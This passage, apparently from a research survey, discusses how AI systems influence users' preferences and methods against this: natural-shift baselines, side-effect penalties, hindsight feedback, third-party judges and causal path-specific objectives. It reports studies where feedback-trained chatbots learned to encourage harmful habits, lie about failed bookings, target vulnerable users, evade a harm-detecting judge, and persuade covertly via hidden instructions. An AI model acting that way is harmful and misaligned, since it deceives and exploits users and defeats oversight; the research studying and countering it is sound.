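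A simulated baseline also contains the errors of the model used to produce it. Carroll and colleagues evaluated their unpenalised long-horizon recommender with both the true rules of their simulation and a model learned from users' choices. Judged by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations, the content they chose was worth −1.09 under the true rules but +2.05 under the learned model, so a harmful recommender appeared mildly beneficial by that measure. The penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one under the learned model, so the model was more reliable for comparing systems than for judging one system alone.

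### Scoring by natural preferences, or requiring them

A designer can use the natural reward evolution in two ways. The natural-shifts objective, the close relative of counterfactual reward functions, scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the agent. It places no limit on what happens to the person's real preferences. The constrained objective scores each action by the person's real preferences at the time, but allows only policies that satisfy

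P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the natural-shifts objective and the constraint disagree. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an AI system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. This outcome is perfect by the preferences he would have had without the system, scoring 0 instead of −1, but it scores −5 by his new preferences, because he misses his higher target and worries about it. The natural-shifts objective therefore favours making him anxious, while the constraint forbids it and leaves him slightly thirsty.

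Both objectives depend on the default action, as the clickbait example shows. Clickbait is initially worth 8 and news 5. The first piece of clickbait destroys the user's trust, and from then on clickbait is worth 0 and news 1. The table gives the best policies over ten steps and, in brackets, the total value to the real user.

| Default action | Natural-shifts objective | Constrained objective |
|---|---|---|
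| News | Clickbait every time (8) | News every time (50) |
| Clickbait | Clickbait once, then news (17) | Clickbait once, then news (17) |

When news is the default, the hypothetical user stays trusting, so a recommender optimizing the natural-shifts objective never stops showing clickbait. It switches to news when clickbait is the default, because the hypothetical user is then disillusioned from the second step. The constraint works well with news as the default, but with clickbait as the default it requires the recommender to disillusion the user, because that would have happened anyway.

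The constraint's other weakness is that it permits very little. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for five examples, including Bob, Derek and Diana, and in all five the constrained agent takes the default action. The examples are small, and in most of them any other action would change the person, so the constraint rules it out.

More realistic settings offer more options, but the constraint is still severe. It requires the two distributions to match exactly, so it forbids any action with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing someone, however useful. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If Nina's assistant warns her about a frost she didn't expect, it changes her beliefs and breaks the constraint. The assistant can weed the garden only if she doesn't notice, or if noticing has no effect on her.

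A designer could allow a margin, or apply the constraint only to certain preferences. Either revision would permit the frost warning. But the designer then has to decide how much preference change is too much, or which changes matter, and the constraint was attractive because it seemed to avoid such decisions.

### Lessons from research on side effects

Researchers had already run into these problems when trying to stop agents from causing damage unrelated to their tasks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes three bad incentives that can result from a poor choice of baseline or of the measure of deviation from it: interference, offsetting and magnitude insensitivity.

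Interference means preventing changes that the agent didn't cause. It arises when the baseline is the starting state, because any change then counts against the agent. An assistant penalised for every departure from Nina's original tastes has a reason to stop her from discovering flowers by herself.

Comparing with an inactive agent removes that reason but can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good effects. The standard example is a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken. A robot penalised for departing from that outcome can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

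The same could happen with a coaching app that earns 20 points when a user gets through a month without cigarettes. The designer subtracts 3 points for each month in which her preferences differ from what they would have been without the app. She would have kept smoking and wanting to smoke, so helping her quit and then leaving her alone scores 20 − (12 × 3) = −16 over a year. If the app can tempt her back to smoking after the first month and loses 4 points for doing so, it scores 20 − 3 − 4 = 13. Doing nothing scores 0, so the highest-scoring plan is to help her quit and then make her relapse.

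A stepwise baseline fixes this by comparing each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that step on. Once the user has quit, inaction leaves her a non-smoker, so the app loses no points for leaving her alone and would lose points for tempting her to smoke. It loses 3 points once, for helping her quit, and scores 17 for the year. Path-specific objectives use the same idea when they start each forecast from the person's current state.

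The drawback of a stepwise baseline is that it ignores the effects of earlier actions. If an app has made someone dependent on it, the dependence becomes part of the starting point, and the app is not penalized for maintaining it. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. A driver who does nothing on a bend will crash, so a driving agent gets no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Similarly, if a user is about to join a pyramid scheme, an assistant that encourages him gets no penalty, since he would have joined regardless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests following the road as a better default for driving, but acknowledges that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. An equivalent default for a conversation about politics would be even harder to define.

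Magnitude insensitivity is a fault in the measure that keeps the penalty from growing with the size of the effect. A penalty based on Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would have this fault if it were the same for any difference from the baseline. An agent that had already changed someone slightly would then receive no further penalty for changing them a great deal.

### A baseline measured in people

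Researchers can randomly assign people to a group that doesn't receive the influence, instead of simulating the uninfluenced person. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. All of them used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

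The 1,106 people in the control group used the same chatbot with the same general instructions, but without the passage on basic income. The remaining 632 also used this version, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Before that conversation, their views differed from the control group's by 0.009 standard deviations, well within chance, so the researchers pooled the two groups as the baseline for the hidden persuasion.

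The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden instruction had a smaller effect partly because people seldom encountered its message, and four in ten people in the persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even so, that group was more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

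The 0.034 is the effect of adding one instruction to a chatbot that people were already using. It excludes any effect the unmodified chatbot had on their views, because that effect was present in every group. When too few conversations touched on economics, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app. Any effect these additions had equally on all groups is also excluded. This is the right design for measuring what a company could achieve by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions. The study would have needed a group without a chatbot to measure how chatbots affect political views in general.

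An earlier test on the same platform used a different baseline. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account, and found a difference of 0.168 standard deviations. The balanced account may also have influenced participants, so the difference might have been larger or smaller if the comparison chatbot had avoided the subject.

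Averages can also hide influence that runs in opposite directions. The hidden instruction moved opponents of basic income towards it by 0.057 and supporters away from it by 0.022. The researchers caught both effects because they measured movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued. Average support across the two groups rose by only about 0.006 because the effects nearly cancelled out. A test based on average support could easily miss a platform that pushed each user further towards their own extreme.

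The main limitation for training is that a control group provides little information about any one person. Even with 2,566 people answering the final survey, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hidden persuasion ran from about zero to 0.069. The natural-shifts objective depends on what Nina would have wanted in month three, but an experiment can only measure what people like her wanted on average.

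### When other systems are already persuading

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the control group is still exposed to other influences. In Velez and colleagues' study, some participants had already used other AI assistants, and they could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. Participants were also living through an election campaign.

One response is to compare a new system with the persuasion people already encounter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. This comparison shows what a campaign would gain by replacing its advertisements with chatbots. If the advertisements have any effect, however, the comparison understates a chatbot's effect on someone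 who would otherwise have seen neither.

If the baseline for each persuasive system includes the others, every one of them can also be judged to have no influence. Suppose Bob uses two video apps, and either one alone would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Removing just one app wouldn't change the outcome, because the other would still convert him. Compared with its own absence, then, each app has no influence on him, though he would have kept his original outlook if he had used neither. The constrained objective makes this worse, because an app whose designers adopted it would have to let Bob become a conspiracy theorist at the same pace as he would have without it, and helping him resist the other app would break the constraint.

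The baseline could instead be a Bob who uses neither app, but the designers would have little evidence about him if nearly everyone like him uses at least one. An objective that pulled the real Bob towards this hypothetical one would also give their app an incentive to counteract the other app's influence. Bob might welcome that, but the same reasoning would justify counteracting the influence of his newspaper, church and friends. Someone has to decide which of these influences count as part of who Bob is before the app can treat any version of him as uninfluenced.

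## Hindsight and third-party feedback for language models

Chatbot developers rarely have a forecast of what an uninfluenced user would want, but they do have ratings. Another group of methods therefore relies on ratings, but asks the user to rate the advice after seeing its results, or asks someone who took no part in the conversation to rate it.

### What thumbs-up ratings can teach

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran the clearest experiments on the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the model's replies more like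 those in the thumbs-up conversations and less like those in the thumbs-down ones.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit they wanted to indulge, such as gambling | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
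| Advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks so that the user would try it |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short planning horizon would not have prevented the behaviour.

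Some of the settings are artificial. For example, the booking tool always fails. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and they don't estimate how often it would. They also accept that many real people would rate a therapist badly for encouraging a relapse, so they split the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group gave sensible ratings. The other gave high ratings for encouraging harmful habits, and the chatbot's notes described its members as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy is the best one for the objective because it earns high ratings from both groups.

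The model learned to target gullible users even when nothing described them as gullible. In a variant with equal numbers of each group, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned even faster to manipulate the users who liked red. In another variant, nothing in the opening messages separated the groups, so the model had to judge from the user's reactions. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

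Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. That is well below 2%, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect faded as the vulnerable group shrank. The two figures also measure different things, since a person in crisis may still give sensible ratings.

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" fits better when an agent changes people more deeply, for instance by giving them new values. Their simulated gamblers already wanted to gamble before the conversation began, and the model exploited how they gave ratings.

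A milder form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but the account doesn't isolate their effect.

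User approval also misled the people checking the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

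*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a production chatbot, gives more mundane reasons for distrusting such ratings. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, and often left early clarifying questions unrated. Models trained to predict the ratings therefore favoured flattery and wordy answers. The developers did not train directly on these predictions. They used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies, which weakens the pressure towards flattery but does not remove it.

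### Rating the result rather than the conversation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace much of the problem to timing. People usually rate an assistant before they find out whether its advice was any good, so they rate it partly on their own predictions, which the assistant has just influenced. Their remedy is called hindsight simulation:

1. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
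2. A world model, here a language model that predicts events, simulates what happens next.
3. The user sees the simulated result and then rates the assistant.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings.

During training, a language model usually plays the user as well.

Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the state of the world and θ the user's preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the total utility the user can expect from then on. It depends on z because the user's state of mind determines what they do. The foresight value is

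E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation.

The hindsight value is

E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs.

The assistant can change the user's beliefs by talking to them, but it can't change how the world model predicts a given decision will turn out, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The assistant can still raise the hindsight value by influencing the user, but only if it steers them towards decisions that the world model predicts will turn out well.

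In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option C has it and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010 and its resolution is unspecified, but an assistant trained on immediate ratings claims B is 8K too. Suppose B is not 8K, and the customer would value an 8K television at $2,000 and any other at $500.

| What the assistant tells the customer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
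|---|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | C | $562 | $562 |
| That B has 8K resolution | B | $990 | −$510 |

Immediate ratings reward the assistant for making the false claim, while hindsight ratings reward it for telling the truth. If the world model wrongly represented B as 8K, the hindsight rating would also be wrong, but nothing the assistant told the customer could cause that mistake.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the simulation has to run. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max. If the simulation stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

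γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. Detecting a slow-acting harm may therefore require a long simulation. The bound also assumes that the rater judges by the utility alone. In practice the rater remembers the conversation, so a charming assistant may still get a better rating than its results justify.

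### Simulated shoppers and real ones

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the assistant sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer has one firm requirement but can't see the features, so they have to ask. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. With "partial hindsight", the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the item they bought meets their requirement. With "oracle hindsight", they learn everything.

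True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the maximum is 1. The table gives averages for a Llama-2-7B shopping assistant. DPO trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO first trains a reward model on them and then uses reinforcement learning.

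| Training | Rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers gave almost perfect ratings to the assistants trained on immediate ratings, even though they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the advice useful, though only modestly. Most of the benefit remained when the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the results. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

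The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
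| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical. A company that surveyed customers at the end of each chat would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant. OpenAI was in roughly this position with its user trial. However, the study was easier than real life because participants received their requirement from the researchers, chose from a few set questions and spent no money of their own. Whether a television is 8K is also a plain fact that a buyer soon discovers.

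Partial hindsight leaves room for deception about anything the customer never finds out. In one transcript, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight describes the $950 model as the only suitable choice, and the customer buys it. The racks adjust, so the purchase looks sound in hindsight, and the customer doesn't learn of the cheaper machine. The true utility is 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm is small here, but the same omission could be serious in medical or financial advice.

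The method also needs simulated people who behave like real ones. For ten shopping scenarios, the language model's choice between two assistants always matched the majority of 30 human raters, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Simulators may do worse where people have to change their minds. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students reacted to feedback on their mistakes in much the same way whether or not it addressed the misconception they were supposed to have. An assistant trained on users like these could learn that the content of its advice hardly matters. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to make simulators more faithful by comparing simulated conversations with real ones and using the differences to rewrite the description of the user.

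Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users later. Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users sent messages the chatbot had drafted and afterwards wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so, and those who do are probably not typical. Recommender systems can collect delayed reactions more easily because people use them every day. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) uses a language model to keep separate records of a person's lasting tastes, passing interests and what the system has been showing them, then ranks items by predicted long-term satisfaction. The separate record of exposure is meant to keep the system from treating repeated exposure as a preference. The method raised long-term value by 6–8% over the best alternative.

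### When the advice changes the rater

Hindsight feedback corrects false expectations but assumes that preferences stay fixed. In the definitions above, θ is the same before and after the advice. The experiments also held preferences fixed, because each simulated shopper's prompt specified a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that the assistant could not change. They therefore can't show what happens when an assistant changes what someone values.

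Carroll and colleagues analyse that case under the name final reward. This objective scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

R(a_0; θ_H) + R(a_1; θ_H) + … + R(a_{H−1}; θ_H).

The argument for optimizing for people's final judgement is that judgement usually improves with time and experience, so the final one should be the best. This is a good reason to trust someone's hindsight about a dishwasher, but not when the agent has influenced the person judging it. Carroll and colleagues call the objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

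The example of Bob shows why. Under real-time reward, converting him earns more than doing nothing only over three or more steps. Under final reward, it earns more even with a single step, because Bob does all the scoring after he is converted. Showing him conspiracy theories then earns 100, while doing nothing earns 10.

Nina's garden is a less extreme case. If her assistant leaves her alone, she plants vegetables for two months and flowers for four. By the end she prefers flowers, so the vegetable months add nothing to the total, which is 40. If the assistant puts her off flowers, she looks back with satisfaction on six months of vegetables, and the total is 60 − 4 = 56. Rating in hindsight therefore gives the assistant a reason to interfere with her tastes.

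Showing the person more of the consequences doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues vary their example of Alice, the woman who asks her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. In this version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and content with it. She might see an accurate forecast of her future and still give the assistant the highest rating, because she no longer minds.

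Ordinary RLHF has something of the same weakness, according to Carroll and colleagues, because people compare replies after reading them.

A developer could instead show the simulated future to Alice as she was before the conversation. That would protect her original wish to be healthy, but it would also bring back preference lock-in. The developer could also ask someone the assistant hasn't been talking to.

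### Judges from outside the conversation

In third-party evaluation, someone other than the user scores the conversation, or vetoes it so that training can't reward it. The evaluator can be a paid annotator or another language model. The assistant can't get a better score from such an evaluator by indulging a craving or creating a new preference. Williams and colleagues add that the assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only look for weaknesses that most annotators share. The protection is weaker when annotators chat with the assistant themselves, because they then reveal something about who they are.

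The shared weaknesses can be serious. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF taught models to convince annotators of wrong answers, even though the annotators had no personal stake in them. Automated judges have weaknesses too. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that predicts which reply people would choose) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

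Williams and colleagues tested vetoes in their four settings. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and removed the harmful ones. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried training the model against the vetoed conversations rather than discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in all four settings.

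The judge's vetoes failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtler manipulation. With vetoes in place, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge missed this even though it could see the failed booking, which the user couldn't, and had instructions to treat hiding an error as deception.

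I think this result follows from how vetoes work. Users' ratings still decide which of the remaining conversations the model learns from, so training favours whatever pleases users without triggering a veto. The veto removes the incentive for manipulation that the judge detects, but makes manipulation it misses relatively more rewarding.

Adding safety data worked worse. Williams and colleagues took as much as 75% of the training data from two public datasets of good and bad replies. The therapy model remained almost as harmful but did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the added data mainly made the problem harder to detect. Even without the added data, those tests were unreliable, because a model that manipulated only 2% of its users scored the same as the original model.

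Judges might do better if they could read the model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues gave the therapy model a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but it also often showed a willingness to deceive the user. But the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and training had visibly made the reasoning more likely to excuse whatever earned high ratings.

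*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) assumes that some judges will always be easy to sway. During training, each prompt carries a label for how suggestible the evaluator is. In an arithmetic test, a model checks a user's answer to a simple sum and earns reward for agreeing with the user, with more reward when the evaluator is more suggestible. Suggestibility ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The model then runs with a label of zero, which it has never seen, ideally having learned to flatter only when the label indicates a suggestible evaluator. This method deliberately teaches the kind of targeting that emerged by accident in the therapy experiment and relies on the label to switch it off. The developer also has to know how suggestible each evaluator is, which is hard to measure in people, although it is easy to specify in the arithmetic test.

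### What outsiders miss

Users know things that outsiders don't, such as what they meant by a question or whether the code ran. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They collected comments in which real users objected to a chatbot's answer, then asked language models to improve the answer with and without the comment. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The weaker model fixed it in 53% with the comment and 26% without it.

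The researchers then selected the cases where the version written with the comment was the only one that fixed the problem, and asked a strong judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two versions. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. It seems to have given too much weight to tone and formatting.

These percentages are uncertain because a language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. The evidence is firmer for errors the researchers planted, such as a swapped cause and effect. On those, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the stronger model and 81% for the weaker one. Judges also did worse on errors they couldn't have fixed alone. As judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix without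 help and 72% on errors it could fix only with a comment.

A model is least reliable as a judge where it most needs correcting, so replacing users with model judges would discard information that the models can't supply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied errors rather than manipulation, and they excluded about half of the comments because each reflected one user's wishes rather than a general fault. An outsider probably knows even less about such wishes than about general faults.

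The two kinds of feedback could work together. A thumbs-up records only that the user was pleased, but a comment may identify a fault that someone else can check. Even telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors they fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points. But if an assistant lost reward for each confirmed complaint, it could increase its reward either by giving better answers or by keeping users from noticing bad ones.

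## What these methods must know about people

A designer can collect ratings without a theory of how people's preferences change. Other methods score an agent by the preferences a person would have had in different circumstances, which the designer has to predict. The table orders the methods roughly by how much the designer must know about preference change.

| Method | What the designer must know about preference change | What else the method relies on |
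|---|---|---|
| Third-party feedback | Nothing | A judge who recognises manipulation |
| Short horizon with approval | Nothing beyond a present reading | An overseer who can tell which actions are promising |
| Decoupled approval | Nothing beyond a present reading | Distortions that raise all ratings equally |
| Hindsight feedback | Nothing beyond a present reading, if the advice leaves preferences alone | An accurate forecast of consequences |
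| Current-reward optimisation | Nothing beyond a present reading, unless people act on their preferences | A reading that separates wants from beliefs |
| Path-specific objectives | How preferences would develop from now on under a default action | A causal diagram that includes every proxy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | How preferences would have developed under a default policy | A model of how feedback reflects preferences |
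| Natural-evolution constraint | How preferences respond to any policy | A clear default action |
| Penalty on predicted shifts | How preferences respond to any policy | A choice model |

The exception for current-reward optimisation is large. When Nina does the planting, her assistant can't evaluate a plan without forecasting how she will respond to it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no explicit forecast, because it can try things on people and count the clicks. The methods in the lower rows need information that trial and error can't supply. A counterfactual objective scores Nina's garden by the tastes she would have if she had never had the assistant, and experience with the real Nina doesn't reveal those. The penalty requires knowing how a recommender changes people, which trial and error would show only by changing them.

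In their general model of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how people move between them. They accept that in practice designers would have to learn both, and decide what counts as part of the person's state rather than the outside world. They argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing whose preferences to serve remains hard even with perfect knowledge.

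### Reading preferences from choices

Suppose Nina picks a gardening video over a cooking video 62% of the time in May and 73% of the time in June. In the choice model from the recommender study, when equal numbers of each video are on offer, her odds of picking gardening are e^(β × gap), where the gap is how much more she values the gardening video and β is again her consistency. So β × gap is about 0.5 in May and 1 in June.

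The gap may have doubled because Nina has grown fonder of gardening. Her tastes may instead be unchanged and β may have doubled, perhaps because she is less tired and chooses more carefully. Or she may have heard that the cook's recipes don't work, which changes her beliefs about the videos but not what she wants from them. The clicks are the same in all three cases. A penalty on preference shifts should apply only in the first, and whether it does depends on what the designer assumed.

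Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. A standard algorithm can learn a hidden state and its link to behaviour together, but they say this works only if the state changes linearly and the designer knows how many dimensions it has. They don't expect either condition to hold for real users. A designer could avoid the choice model by predicting behaviour alone, but would then have no separate estimate of what people want.

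Even the right choice model may not be enough to identify people's preferences, because several distributions of preferences can produce the same choices. The network still recovered good estimates in the experiments. The researchers attribute this to restricting its output to a mixture of bell-shaped curves around the circle of possible preferences.

They also tested a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β. Its estimates of users' preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, which the researchers calculated with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. Larger errors in β worsened both these estimates and the network's click predictions, so a designer could compare choice models by how well they predict clicks. But this only helps when the models make different click predictions, and for Nina they make the same ones. The test was also mild because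 it changed only β, while a designer may have the wrong formula for real people.

The penalty depends on estimates of how the same user would have developed under random recommendations, and these were generally somewhat less accurate. The training data also made these estimates easier, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the random mix 80% of the time. A company that has always ranked its posts would have few such records.

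### Effects that no experiment can measure

More data would improve those estimates, but some of what a path-specific objective needs is beyond any experiment. Suppose an assistant can send gardeners a cheerful newsletter, and the default is to send a plain one. Reading either newsletter teaches people when to sow vegetables and also gives them a taste for vegetables. A harvest is worth 10 if the gardener has both the knowledge and the taste, and 0 otherwise. The choice of newsletter affects the harvest along two paths:

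- newsletter → reading → knowledge → harvest
- newsletter → reading → taste → harvest

Taste is the delicate state, so the objective counts the newsletter's effect through the gardener's knowledge and excludes its effect through the gardener's taste. To score the cheerful newsletter, the designer must combine what a gardener would know after receiving it with the taste the same gardener would have after receiving the plain one.

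In each of two hypothetical towns, half the gardeners would read the cheerful newsletter if they received it, and half would read the plain one. In the first town, the same people would read either one. In the second, the people who would read the cheerful newsletter are those who would ignore the plain one.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Average harvest if everyone receives the cheerful newsletter | 5 | 5 |
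| Average harvest if everyone receives the plain newsletter | 5 | 5 |
| Path-specific score of the cheerful newsletter | 5 | 0 |

Whether an experimenter chose which newsletter to send, made people read it or even set their tastes directly, the averages would be the same in both towns. To tell the towns apart, the experimenter would have to know how the same gardener would respond to each newsletter at the same moment. Sending one after the other doesn't help, because the first may change how the gardener responds to the second.

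*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proves that, in models without hidden common causes, experiments fail to determine the effect if and only if some variable lies on an open path from the action and has both an open path and a blocked path onwards to the outcome. Here that variable is reading. It is usually called a "recanting witness", because it would have to pass on one version of the action along the open path and a different version along the blocked one. In *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the same requirement is that each arrow out of the action can carry only one version of the action. In the example, the arrow from newsletter to reading would have to carry both. The problem doesn't arise over a single step, because the action reaches the person's taste and the rest of the world through separate arrows.

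In a simulation, the designer can run the same gardener twice, with the same chance events, and change only the newsletter. But a simulation of either town would fit all the experimental data equally well, so the designer's choice of simulation determines the score.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that assumptions about independence between hypothetical situations could also help. The common assumption that the chance events behind different variables are independent is too weak here, because both towns satisfy it. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) study what else might work in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. One sufficient condition is a linear outcome in which the two paths don't interact. If knowledge and taste each added 5 points to the harvest separately, the score would be 5 in both towns.

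Another option is to replace the gardener's own default taste with that of a randomly chosen gardener who received the plain newsletter. Experiments can estimate this substitute, but the result, 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5, is wrong in both towns. In simulations where the same influence helps some people and harms others, Le and colleagues found that substitute effects had a different sign from the real ones in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario. A designer relying on them could mistake a harmful effect for a useful one. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues also show how a designer can use data to calculate limits on the size of the error.

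Holding taste at its recorded value avoids the problem, because the score then doesn't depend on what the gardener would otherwise have read. The designer still has to decide how to divide the world into variables and to observe the taste. Farquhar and colleagues concede that observation is hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

### Training against a learned model

A designer who can't experiment on users may train the agent on a learned model of them. Every such model contains errors, and optimisation tends to favour agents whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a hundred recommenders all have a true value of 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by +3 or −3 at random. The errors average out to about zero, but the recommender with the highest estimate will almost certainly be one rated at 13. That recommender could be one that changes people's preferences in a way the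 model wrongly predicts to be harmless. The danger is greatest for new kinds of manipulation, since the model's training data contain no examples of them.

Carroll and colleagues compared long-horizon recommenders trained on the true rules of their simulation with ones trained on the learned user model. The score was again engagement plus the value of users' choices under their initial and natural preferences.

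| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True rules | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | True rules | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model gave the unpenalised recommender trained on it more than twice its true score, but gave the penalised one slightly less than its true score. It still ranked the two penalised recommenders highest.

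Most of the gap between 3.36 and 7.17 came from the value of users' choices under their natural preferences, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The likely cause is that the recommender trained on the model took users into situations that the training histories rarely covered. Little of the gap came from that recommender exploiting the model. It was unpenalised, so it optimised only engagement, which the model estimated almost exactly, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. The model also overestimated the value of the unpenalised recommender trained on the true rules, by 2.58, and that recommender had no opportunity to exploit the model.

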